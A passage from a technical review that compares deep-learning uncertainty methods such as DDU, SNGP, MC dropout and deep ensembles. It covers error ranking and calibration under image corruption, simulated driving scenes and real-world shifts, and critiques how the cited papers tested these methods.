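| Ordinary network | softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| MC dropout | mutual information | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Deep ensemble | mutual information | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | Dempster-Shafer metric | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
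| DDU | feature density | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | feature density | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DCU | feature density | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| PostNet | feature density | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| DUQ | distance to class center | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10-C, DDU gave a randomly chosen wrong prediction a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one about 67% of the time, compared with 78% for softmax entropy and 85% for the ensemble. Measured by rAULC, ranking predictions by DDU score achieved 44% of the gain from a perfect ranking, compared with 71% for softmax entropy. The DDU network and the ordinary network were about equally accurate on clean images (88.4% and 88.2%), so a difference in accuracy does not explain the gap.

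MC dropout and the ensemble were the two best methods on both datasets, and their order depended on the measure. SNGP was the only single-pass method to beat softmax entropy on both datasets and both measures. Its lead in AUROC was 5 points on CIFAR-10-C and less than 3 on CIFAR-100-C.

The other three density methods did better than DDU. On CIFAR-10-C their AUROC was within about a point of softmax entropy's, and on CIFAR-100-C it was one to four points lower. Feature density can therefore rank errors better than it did in DDU, but none of the four density methods clearly improved on softmax entropy.

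MIR beat DDU by 12 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10-C and 9 on CIFAR-100-C, which is odd because both fit one Gaussian per class to the features of a trained network. Postels and colleagues attribute DDU's poor result to its attempt to preserve distances. They also computed the two densities differently, using all the Gaussians together for MIR but only the most likely one for DDU, though this probably made little difference. With ten equally common classes, the choice can change the difference in log density between two images by at most log 10, or about 2.3. Even among points from a single Gaussian with 100 features, log density has a standard deviation of about 7.

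DDU's results are about what one would expect from a score that responds to corruption but carries little information about errors. Score A in the example with 200 images, which measured only corruption, had a pooled AUROC of 0.70 and an rAULC of 0.48. The accuracies in that example were invented, so the resemblance proves nothing by itself. The plots for single severities are a better check, and Postels and colleagues report that density methods were worse at ranking errors across the severities.

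### What DDU's own corruption plot measures

DDU looks much better on CIFAR-10-C in the preprint by Mukhoti and colleagues. They plotted AUROC, averaged over corruption types, against corruption intensity for a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a ResNet-50, a ResNet-110 and a DenseNet-121. Each plot compares DDU's density with SNGP, softmax entropy and the predictive entropy of an ensemble. They report that DDU beat the other single-pass methods on this test with every architecture, and that it often matched ensembles across their OOD tests.

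That plot comes from their OOD detection experiments, where CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10-C is an unfamiliar one, as are photographs of house numbers. They therefore plot AUROC for detecting shift, which measures how well the scores separate corrupted images from clean ones. Postels and colleagues instead report AUROC for ranking errors. The two papers' results can both be right because these metrics measure different things.

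Under mild corruption, a score that is ideal for one question can look useless for the other. Suppose a network gets a share $e_0$ of clean images and a share $e_s$ of corrupted images wrong. Suppose also that a score ranks every wrong prediction above every right one and contains no other information. A corrupted image then wins against a clean one whenever the first is wrong and the second is right, loses in the opposite case, and wins half the time otherwise. This gives

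$$\text{shift-detection AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e_s(1-e_0) - e_0(1-e_s)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e_s - e_0}{2}$$

If a light blur lowers accuracy from 96% to 90%, this perfect error detector gets a shift-detection AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. If a heavy blur lowers accuracy to 50%, the detector gets 0.73. A score that reached 0.9 on the lightly blurred images would have to give high uncertainty to many images that the network still classifies correctly.

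Real scores can do fairly well on both tests, because corruption often lowers a network's confidence before it causes errors. But the height of the curve in the DDU plot doesn't show whether the density detects errors.

### Error ranking on ImageNet

Differences between methods on CIFAR's tiny images may not carry over to ordinary photographs. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 19 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 and all but DUQ on ImageNet. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with each method. For CIFAR-10, they used Wide-ResNet-28-10, the main network in the DDU paper. They ran each method with five random seeds and tuned its settings for error-ranking AUROC on held-out images. Where a method produces several sets of probabilities, they tried up to 14 ways of turning them into one score and used the best.

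On clean ImageNet images, most methods ranked errors about as well as the ordinary network, with AUROCs within 0.014 of its score. As corruption increased, accuracy fell from about 78% for the ordinary network to below 25% at severity 5, but the error-ranking AUROC of almost every method stayed nearly constant. The Mahalanobis method was the exception and ranked errors poorly on both clean and corrupted images.

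Mucsányi and colleagues included DDU but used its density only for OOD detection, so its result on this task doesn't show how well density predicts errors. For the other tasks, they used whichever score based on DDU's softmax output worked best. They explain that the DDU paper proposes no single score for errors, and that adding density and entropy together works badly because the density term is usually much larger.

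The Mahalanobis method is the closest thing to a test of feature density here. It also fits Gaussians to the features of a trained network, but it differs from DDU in several ways:

1. All classes share one covariance matrix.
2. It measures distances at several layers of the network, not just the last one before the output.
3. It first alters each image slightly, in the direction that brings it closer to the nearest class. This is meant to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.
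4. It combines the layers with weights learned from a mixture of clean and corrupted images.

In this benchmark, the corrupted images in step 4 had severity 2, so the method was trained to detect corruption but not errors. Its failure shows that a density score tuned to detect corruption can be nearly useless for ranking errors. The failure is weaker evidence about DDU, which uses no corrupted images before the test.

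The Mahalanobis method was better at ranking errors when the researchers mixed clean and corrupted images. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that it detects corrupted images well, and the classifier is wrong more often on those images. This real experiment shows the same pooling effect that helped score A. Postels and colleagues' main figures also pool clean images with all the severities, so pooling may have helped DDU there too.

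The same benchmark also tested how well the scores separate clean ImageNet images from images corrupted at severity 2. The Mahalanobis method came first, as expected from its training, but ensembles overtook it at severity 3, and it fell below the ordinary network at severities 4 and 5. DDU's density came last at severity 2, with an AUROC of 0.675. The density was therefore weak on ImageNet even at detecting corruption, which it had done well in the DDU paper.

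This may have happened for two reasons that have little to do with the idea behind DDU. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features in a ResNet-50, so DDU's covariance matrices need adjusting, as they do on CIFAR-100. The network also started from weights trained without spectral normalization, so adding it later may not have changed the features much.

Last place in this test is also weaker evidence against a method than it seems, because a perfect error detector would have come last. Mucsányi and colleagues report that corruption at severity 2 reduces accuracy by 27%. By the formula above, a perfect error detector with no other information would get an AUROC of about 0.64 if they mean percentage points, or 0.61 if they mean 27% of the original accuracy. Every method in the benchmark, including DDU, scored higher than both values.

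The researchers correlated the results of all the methods across tasks to see whether methods that did well at one task also did well at others. Most measures were correlated to some extent, but OOD detection was the exception, so a good detection result was little guide to how well a method would rank errors.

The density method PostNet was one of the two best methods at ranking errors on ImageNet at every severity in Mucsányi and colleagues' tests, although Postels and colleagues had found it about level with softmax entropy on CIFAR-10-C. PostNet uses its densities to compute class probabilities and so to predict the class, whereas DDU doesn't use its density for prediction. The comparison also depends on scoring, because Postels and colleagues used PostNet's density itself, while Mucsányi and colleagues used the best of many scores. PostNet also classified fewer images correctly than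 the ordinary network, and its advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from all methods.

### Why CIFAR results may not carry over

On CIFAR-10, Mucsányi and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about as much as it had on ImageNet, but this time error ranking also got worse for practically every method as the corruption increased. They suggest that ImageNet covers such a wide range of natural images that corrupted ones are less foreign to the network. The two experiments also used different architectures, and only the ImageNet networks were pretrained, so the dataset may not be the whole explanation.

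The methods also ranked differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two datasets was 0.52 for error-ranking AUROC, 0.58 for rAULC and 0.37 for OOD detection, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean unrelated orders. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a method for large images by its results on CIFAR-10. The same caution applies to both the favorable results in the DDU paper and the unfavorable ones from Postels and colleagues.

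They also found that error-ranking AUROC and rAULC had a correlation of 0.98 across methods on ImageNet. The two columns for each dataset in Postels and colleagues' table therefore probably measure nearly the same thing, so DDU's last place in both should not count as two separate failures.

### Was it a fair test of DDU?

Postels and colleagues wrote their own version of DDU, which appears to have been a poor one. It separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers, the kind of task DDU was designed for, with an AUROC of only 0.66, compared with 0.98 in the DDU paper. Its failure to rank errors may therefore be due more to this version than to the method.

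Several differences in the set-up could have contributed. Their DDU network classified 88% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Mukhoti and colleagues' main network classified 96%. Their appendix lists a ResNet-18 backbone with only 100 features for CIFAR-10, whereas the main text lists a ResNet-50. The appendix also describes fitting the Gaussians over 100 rounds with 64 batches of images, whereas the original method computes the means and covariances directly in one pass over the whole training set. At the batch size they used for training, 64 batches would be about 8,200 of the 50,000 images.

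They also tested only one type of backbone on CIFAR. Mukhoti and colleagues had found that density worked well for detection on several residual networks but not on VGG-16, so its detection quality depends on the architecture. Tests on a single type of backbone can't show whether its error ranking does too.

The choice of regularization may also have put DDU at a disadvantage. Postels and colleagues set the strength of each method's regularization by the loss on validation images. Spectral normalization is meant to keep the features of unfamiliar images distinct, but this loss measures only how much probability the network gives the correct class on familiar images. For CIFAR-10, the procedure selected a cap of 7, which allows each layer to stretch distances up to sevenfold and may hardly constrain the network. Mucsányi and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning for error ranking directly,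 but they didn't use DDU's density for that task.

Postels and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with many different settings, rotated the test digits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20, and compared the strength of the distance-preserving regularization with the rAULC. For MIR, stronger regularization was associated with better error ranking (correlation 0.76). For DDU, the correlation was weak (−0.30). They conclude that regularization strength does not reliably predict the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

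This experiment is inconclusive about DDU. The network had three plain layers of 100 units each, and the description mentions no residual connections. Spectral normalization can't prevent feature collapse without them. Rotation is also an awkward kind of gradual shift, since a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9.

Postels and colleagues scored the ensemble by the disagreement between its members, which probably favored DDU. Mucsányi and colleagues found that scores of this type were among the worst for ranking an ensemble's errors on clean ImageNet images. If the same holds for corrupted CIFAR images, an ensemble scored by predictive entropy would have been further ahead of DDU.

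### Density alone and the two-score rule

DDU was meant to find errors by checking the density first and then the softmax entropy. The most basic objection to these tests is that they don't evaluate this two-step rule. Postels and colleagues left the entropy out of DDU's score, and Mucsányi and colleagues left out the density when they tested error ranking.

Mucsányi and colleagues' other findings give some support to using two scores. The Mahalanobis score and the entropy of an ordinary network had a rank correlation of only 0.15, so they contain largely different information. The Mahalanobis score was also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, while most other scores were moderately correlated with that disagreement. The researchers propose pairing a density score of this kind with an ordinary network's entropy, which is close to what DDU does.

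Whether the pair would rank errors better than entropy alone depends on what low density means for corrupted images. Suppose every image has the same severity of blur, and entropy alone ranks errors with an AUROC of 0.80. The rule sets a density threshold, puts all images below it at the top of the list in random order, and sorts the rest by entropy. If low density is unrelated to errors at this severity, the rule can only do harm:

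| Share of images below the density threshold | Error-ranking AUROC |
|---|---|
| none | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.58 |

The loss grows with the share of images that the density rule rejects, and heavier corruption generally pushes more images below a fixed threshold. The rule would improve on entropy only if the network misclassified the rejected images considerably more often than the others at the same severity. That is plausible for images so badly damaged that the network misclassifies them with high confidence, because entropy misses these errors. It is less plausible for mild blur, where the network still classifies most of the rejected images correctly.

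## Does the result hold for driving scenes and other realistic shifts?

After their CIFAR tests, Postels and colleagues tested uncertainty methods on street scenes from simulated drives in which the sun sank and the rain increased. DDU's density was slightly worse than chance at picking out a network's errors, and plain softmax entropy did about as well as SNGP or an ensemble. Density scores did better in a benchmark of medical and satellite images, but they still detected few errors when the whole test set came from a new source.

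### From one label per image to one label per pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, building or sky, to every pixel of an image. Postels and colleagues treat each pixel as a separate classification problem with its own prediction and uncertainty score. The AUROC and rAULC measure how well these scores separate incorrect predictions from correct ones.

The network is a DRN-A-50, a residual network built for segmentation. It turns an image into a coarse grid with one feature vector at each location. The last layer of an ordinary network applies the same linear map at every location to get the logits, and the software then enlarges them to the size of the image.

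For SNGP, they replace this last layer with a Gaussian process that has the same parameters at every location.

In this test, DDU and MIR (the density method that trains its features to reconstruct the image) both use a mixture of 20 Gaussians fitted to features from the training images. They apply the mixture at each location separately, which assumes that a feature vector is equally likely anywhere in the image. They then interpolate between locations to give each pixel a density.

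### Corrupted streets and a simulated sunset

Cityscapes is a collection of street photographs taken from a car. Cityscapes-C applies the same types of corruption to these photographs that CIFAR-10-C applies to CIFAR-10, so it tests methods on larger and more complex scenes but not on more natural changes.

CARLA-C is meant to be more realistic. Postels and colleagues made it with CARLA, a driving simulator, and trained the networks on midday drives through four simulated towns. They recorded 32 sequences per town, each with 500 frames at ten frames per second. For the shifted images, they kept the route and the surrounding objects the same and changed one of two conditions:

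- **Time of day:** the sun sinks from 90 degrees above the horizon to 5 degrees below it, in steps of 5 degrees down to 15 and steps of 1 degree after that.
- **Rain:** the rain gets heavier in four steps, with more cloud, wetter ground and stronger reflections.

The smaller steps cover the period when the scene changes fastest. They also put 20 of the 36 sun angles below 15 degrees. If every angle has the same number of images, more than half of the time-of-day images show a low sun or no sun.

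The table includes mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual accuracy measure for segmentation. It is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. Postels and colleagues measured mIoU on unshifted images but pooled all levels of shift for AUROC and rAULC.

| Method | Cityscapes-C mIoU | Cityscapes-C AUROC | Cityscapes-C rAULC | CARLA-C mIoU | CARLA-C AUROC | CARLA-C rAULC |
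|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.503 | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.422 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| MC dropout | 0.506 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.410 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.525 | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.428 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.519 | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.424 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.505 | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.408 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.504 | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.412 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

The results on Cityscapes-C resemble those on corrupted CIFAR images. Both density methods are 8 to 9 AUROC points worse than softmax entropy at ranking errors, although their networks segment clean images about as well as the ordinary network.

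In Postels and colleagues' results on CARLA-C, SNGP is slightly below softmax entropy on both measures, by 0.001 in AUROC and 0.005 in rAULC. These figures don't support their claim that SNGP, which they call the only single-pass method to beat softmax entropy consistently, also did so on CARLA-C. The ensemble has the highest AUROC but softmax entropy has the highest rAULC, so their statement that ensembles did best on CARLA-C holds only for AUROC. MC dropout is below softmax entropy on both measures.

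These gaps are too small to rank softmax entropy, SNGP and the ensemble on CARLA-C. The table doesn't report the spread between training runs, and the paper gives the number of runs as five in the main text but three in the appendix. The large number of pixels doesn't help much, because neighboring pixels tend to be wrong together. It is safer to treat the three methods as tied, which would mean that the ensemble's extra networks barely improved error ranking on this test.

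Pooled figures can still hide a difference in the worst conditions. Postels and colleagues show one scene with the sun 5 degrees below the horizon, in which every network pictured labels almost the whole sky as "building". Softmax entropy is high only near the edges of objects, so the ordinary network is confident about most of the sky. MC dropout, SNGP and MIR give the mislabelled areas higher uncertainty. This is one example and does not include DDU, but it shows a kind of error that softmax entropy can miss.

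### What a negative rAULC means

Suppose a network labels 80% of pixels correctly, and a user discards the half with the highest uncertainty. If 90% of the remaining pixels are correct, the uncertainty score has helped. If only 79% are correct, discarding pixels at random would have worked better. The rAULC is negative when discarding by uncertainty is, on balance across all possible cut-offs, worse than discarding at random.

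DDU's AUROC of 0.467 on CARLA-C is also below chance. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to only 0.533, so the density carried almost no usable information about errors.

This failure differs from the one on CIFAR-10-C, where DDU's results looked like those of a score that measures corruption alone. The networks make more errors after sunset, so a score that measured only darkness would rank errors better than chance on the pooled images. DDU's density did not. Either it failed to fall as the scenes grew darker, or it ranked pixels within the same conditions badly enough to cancel the gain from pooling.

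The mislabeled sky is one possible explanation. If the features of a dark sky resemble those of buildings, its pixels get a high density and a wrong label. Correctly labeled pixels of rare objects may get a low density, because the training images contain few like them. The sky fills a large part of many frames, so this alone could push the AUROC below 0.5. Postels and colleagues do not test this explanation.

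### Could the mixture fitting explain DDU's collapse?

Postels and colleagues chose 20 components to match the number of classes, but they do not say whether they used labels to assign features to components, as the original DDU does. Without labels, a fitting algorithm places components where they best fit the bulk of the features. It may use several for road, which covers a large share of most street scenes, and none for traffic lights. Correctly classified traffic lights would then get low densities.

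Postels and colleagues describe the fitting in more detail in their appendix, but only for MIR, and there they give 10 components instead of 20. They drew 100,000 random feature vectors from the training set and reduced each from 1,024 numbers to 32 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training features vary most. That is plenty of data for ten Gaussians in 32 dimensions. The reduction is more worrying because it removes directions in which the training features hardly vary, and an unfamiliar image may stand out in one of those. If they treated DDU's features the same way, they removed part of what its density is meant to detect.

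MIR is a rough control for DDU, since the paper describes the same kind of mixture for both. On Cityscapes-C, the two have almost the same AUROC, so a shared weakness in the fitting could explain why both score below softmax entropy. But on CARLA-C, MIR reaches 0.744 and DDU only 0.467. The fitting alone cannot explain that gap unless it suits MIR's features much better than DDU's. The other possible causes are the features themselves and the settings used to train them. The appendix lists segmentation training settings for SNGP and MIR but none for DDU, so readers cannot check how tightly spectral normalization constrained DDU's network.

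DDU's developers had already published their own version for segmentation in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2021). They fit one Gaussian to each class and use it at every position in the image. They compared the average features of each class at pairs of distant pixels and found that the averages for one class at two positions were much closer together than the averages for different classes, so separate Gaussians for each position were unnecessary.

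They tested this version on the Pascal VOC photographs, which the published DDU paper also used. The segmentation network was DeepLab-v3+ with a 101-layer residual backbone. At most uncertainty thresholds, DDU beat softmax entropy, MC dropout and a three-network ensemble, both in how often its confident pixel predictions were correct and in how often it flagged wrong ones as uncertain.

DDU's lead on both measures is some evidence that its density contains information about errors. Marking more pixels as uncertain at random would catch more errors (marking 90% of pixels would catch about 90% of them), but it would not make the remaining confident pixels more accurate. In one example, the density was low across a large patch that the network had mislabeled, while softmax entropy was high only along the patch's edges.

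The two papers disagree about DDU, but they also differ in the images, the network, how they fit the Gaussians and the measures. Most importantly, Mukhoti and colleagues used no shifted images. Their result shows that density can help find errors on familiar scenes when the Gaussians follow the labels. A fair test of DDU on driving scenes would apply that version to CARLA-C, which neither paper did.

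Two other papers from 2022 oversimplify this evidence. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS* (2022) cites Postels and colleagues for the claim that all these single-pass methods are less reliable under shift than typical Bayesian approaches. That fits the results for DDU and MIR, but SNGP had a higher rAULC than the ensemble on Cityscapes-C and beat MC dropout on both measures on CARLA-C. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) lists MIR as the only such method known to work on segmentation, although DDU and SNGP networks had both segmented clean scenes about as accurately as ordinary networks.

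### New hospitals, countries and weather

CARLA-C is a simulation. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) included real road conditions in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, using single objects, such as vehicles and traffic signs, cut out of several driving datasets. Their tests cover real bad weather, simulated rain and fog, and unusual objects. Accuracy fell below 80% in heavy rain. They compared only ensembles and variants of MC dropout, so their benchmark does not show how well a density score would perform.

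*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) measures how far a classifier that abstains on uncertain inputs falls short of one that ranks its predictions perfectly. The shortfall grew as the shift became more severe. The tests included CIFAR-10-C and Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system. The account of these tests does not mention feature density, but it shows that weaker error ranking under shift is not unique to density methods.

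Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) included density scores in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* Their networks predict a number from an image, such as the volume of a heart chamber, together with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They adjusted the intervals so that 90% contained the true value on validation images, then measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, on shifted test images. Coverage below 90% means the network is overconfident.

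The density score is based on DDU, but regression has no classes, so Gustafsson and colleagues fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the network's 512 features. The system gives no answer if an image's density is lower than that of 95% of the validation images. They compared this with a rule that rejects images when the network predicts a high variance, and with an ensemble of five networks that answers every time. All figures are percentages, with the share of images answered in brackets.

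| Task and shift | One network | One network, density rule | One network, variance rule | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth from satellite images, new African countries | 84.5 | 85.1 (94) | 84.7 (93) | 86.6 |
| Heart volume, larger volumes than in training | 73.1 | 75.2 (71) | 74.8 (69) | 79.6 |
| Brain tumor size, new scans from the same collection | 87.4 | 88.4 (97) | 87.9 (98) | 86.8 |
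| Skin lesion size, Austria to Australia | 79.7 | 82.2 (85) | 80.0 (78) | 82.3 |
| Area of cell nuclei, new hospitals | 58.9 | 59.6 (91) | 58.9 (over 99) | 54.9 |
| Area of buildings, US cities to rural Austria | 69.9 | 76.5 (65) | 72.6 (71) | 81.2 |

The density rule gave higher coverage than the variance rule on all six datasets, so density did better against a low-compute baseline here than on corrupted CIFAR images. But the gains over making predictions for every image were mostly small, and coverage never reached 90%. On heart volume, the ensemble's coverage was 79.6% on all images, while the density rule's was 75.2% on the 71% of images it accepted. The ensemble's intervals for heart volume were also narrower on the validation images (40 units on average, compared with 52), so its higher coverage did not come from wider intervals.

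The same density rule worked almost perfectly on four synthetic datasets. Gustafsson and colleagues trained networks to count cells or estimate the angle of a chair, but left either the extremes or the middle of the range of counts or angles out of training. The test images covered the full range, and the second column below is based on the assumption that they are spread evenly over it.

| Synthetic test | Share within the training range | Share answered | Coverage without the rule | Coverage with the rule |
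|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, extremes left out | 50% | 54% | 54% | 89% |
| Cells, middle left out | 50% | 49% | 66% | 89% |
| Chairs, extremes left out | 67% | 66% | 62% | 90% |
| Chairs, middle left out | 67% | 65% | 69% | 91% |

The share of images answered is close to the share within the training range, which suggests that the density separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost exactly. The unfamiliar images were also the ones the network got wrong. On the cell images with the extremes left out, the averages imply that the interval contained the true value for only about 14% of the rejected images.

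On heart volume, by contrast, the density rule rejected many images as unusual, but the intervals for about 68% of them contained the true value, not far below the 75% for the images it accepted. On cell nuclei, the rule rejected only 9% of the images, compared with the 5% expected without any shift, although the network's coverage had dropped to 59%.

Gustafsson and colleagues say the reason for the gap between synthetic and real data is unclear, and suggest that real images may need better density models. Using two or eight Gaussians instead of four in the existing model made no consistent difference, and neither did adding spectral normalization.

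Another possible reason is that each synthetic test pools familiar images with unfamiliar ones, so a score can raise coverage just by separating the two groups. When all the test images come from another country or hospital, there may be no familiar images to keep.

A second feature-based score measures the distance from an image's features to those of the ten nearest training images. On the building images, rejecting those with the largest distances lowered coverage from 70% to 65%, because about 95% of the rejected images had an interval that contained the true value. Rejecting images at random would have worked better, as it would have with DDU on CARLA-C.

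## Do these methods keep predicted probabilities calibrated under shift?

Calibration does not apply to DDU's density, because a density is not the probability that a prediction is correct. The ECE that Mukhoti and colleagues report for DDU is therefore that of the network's softmax, which DDU leaves unchanged. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.85%, compared with 0.76% for an ensemble and 1.8% for SNGP. This is a good result, but it does not measure the density or calibration on shifted images.

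A developer could turn density into a probability by measuring the share of correct predictions at each density level on held-out images. The conversion would stay valid under shift only if accuracy at each density level stayed the same. Any correction learned from clean images relies on a similar assumption. The best-studied example is temperature scaling, a simpler method.

### Recalibrating on clean images

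Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, $T$, before the softmax. Developers choose the $T$ that maximizes the probability of the correct labels on held-out images. A $T$ above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing the class it predicts.

Suppose a two-class network typically produces logits of 4 and 0 on clean images. Its confidence is 0.98, but it is right only 90% of the time. Setting $T = 1.82$ lowers the confidence to 0.90. Now a blur cuts accuracy to 70% and narrows the gap between the logits to 3.5. With the same $T$, the confidence is 0.87, which is 17 points too high, compared with 27 points without scaling. Matching the 70% accuracy would require a $T$ of about 4.1.

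Ovadia and colleagues measured this effect in 2019 on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, one for each combination of corruption type and severity. Their ensemble had ten networks. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the 80 versions, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 lower quartile | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet lower quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
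|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| MC dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error throughout, but the error was still 18% or more on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. The ensemble's advantage was mostly in the harder cases. At the lower quartile of error, MC dropout did slightly better than the ensemble on both datasets, and temperature scaling did slightly better on CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of filters in a network did not improve calibration under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. Most of the ensemble's gain came from the first five networks.

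The ordinary network's row is a rough guide to how DDU's softmax might behave on corrupted images, since DDU also takes its probabilities from a single softmax. But DDU trains with spectral normalization, which can change the softmax considerably, as it did in the CIFAR-100 detection tests. Ovadia and colleagues also used a much smaller network than those in the DDU paper.

The methods ranked differently in a test on advertising clicks, where Ovadia and colleagues created shift by randomly replacing the values of categorical features, such as those describing the user or the advertisement. The ordinary network had a median ECE of 9.7%. Temperature scaling raised it to 11.3%, while the ensemble had 10.0% and MC dropout had 8.5%.

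Ovadia and colleagues also tried a Gaussian-process output layer on CIFAR-10. It did not outperform two other methods that model uncertainty only in the last layer, both of which did worse overall than the ordinary network on shifted images. This design predates SNGP and approximates the Gaussian process differently, so SNGP has to be tested separately.

### SNGP on mildly corrupted images

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested SNGP independently on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer residual network. They measured both ECE and a signed version of it that subtracts confidence from accuracy without taking absolute values, so underconfidence is positive and overconfidence is negative. Summed over all bins, the signed version equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the average confidence in the table below.

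The last column is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct class. Lower is better, and a method can lower it by being more accurate or better calibrated. The corrupted images have severity 1, the mildest.

| Method | Images | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | clean | 92.5 | 97.0 | 4.5 | 0.296 |
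| | corrupted | 87.2 | 95.2 | 8.0 | 0.518 |
| SNGP | clean | 91.7 | 84.1 | 7.6 | 0.380 |
| | corrupted | 86.7 | 79.8 | 7.4 | 0.560 |
| MC dropout | clean | 92.7 | 92.0 | 0.8 | 0.216 |
| | corrupted | 87.2 | 87.6 | 1.1 | 0.400 |
| Deep ensemble | clean | 94.4 | 94.1 | 1.0 | 0.174 |
| | corrupted | 90.3 | 90.6 | 1.4 | 0.305 |

On corrupted images, SNGP's expected calibration error (ECE) was about the same as the ordinary network's, given the spread between runs, and the ensemble's was about a fifth of SNGP's. SNGP's likelihood was worse than the ordinary network's on both sets of images.

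The confidence column is more favorable to SNGP. Corruption lowered SNGP's accuracy by 5.0 points and its confidence by 4.3, while the ordinary network lost 5.3 points of accuracy but only 1.8 of confidence. SNGP's confidence therefore followed the shift fairly closely, but it was about 8 points too low on clean images and stayed too low under corruption.

The choice of $\lambda$ may explain SNGP's underconfidence. This factor, normally about 0.39, controls how strongly SNGP's variance shrinks the logits. Seligmann and colleagues used a value of 20 from an earlier benchmark and did not tune it further. A variance of 0.1 divides the logits by 1.02 with the standard value and by 1.73 with theirs. A smaller $\lambda$, chosen on clean held-out images, might have removed much of the underconfidence, but it could also have weakened SNGP's response to corruption, since $\lambda$ controls both.

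Tuning would not close the accuracy gap of more than three points between SNGP and the ensemble on corrupted images. The results at severity 1 also don't show how SNGP's confidence behaves under heavy corruption, where calibration usually fails. At severity 3, ECE had risen to 12.8% for the ordinary network, 4.7% for MC dropout and 2.7% for the ensemble.

### When averaging hurts calibration

An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members:

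$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k\, p_m(k)$$

Here $p_m(k)$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to class $k$. The two sides are equal only when the networks share a top class. Averaging therefore tends to lower confidence, and it usually raises accuracy. Both changes improve calibration if the members are overconfident, as ordinary networks usually are on corrupted images. If the members are calibrated or underconfident, averaging leaves the ensemble underconfident.

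Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembling worsened the calibration of SWAG, a method that averages one network's predictions over many weight settings sampled around the end of its training. On CIFAR-10 images at severity 3, a single SWAG model had an ECE of 3.2%, with confidence slightly too low. An ensemble of SWAG models had an ECE of 11.7%, nearly as bad as the ordinary network's 12.8%, though the ensemble's confidence was too low and the ordinary network's was too high. The ensemble was also more accurate than the single SWAG model (83.9% against 80.6%) and had a better likelihood. A user who cares most about avoiding confident mistakes might reasonably prefer the ensemble despite its worse ECE.

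The same researchers tested realistic shifts with WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data come from new places, times or people. Three of their tasks involved classifying images:

- animals photographed by camera traps in new locations
- satellite images taken in different years from the training images
- microscope images of cells from new experimental batches

On these tasks, ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated on the shifted images than single models. On two text tasks, detecting toxic comments and predicting the star ratings of product reviews, they did not improve accuracy and barely improved calibration. Calibration did need improving, since the ordinary network's confidence was 32 points higher than its accuracy on the group of comments where it was least accurate.

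Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because their members started from the same pretrained weights and made similar predictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the members of their image ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights, except in the last layers, and those ensembles worked. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a small language model, so the failure may be specific to that model.

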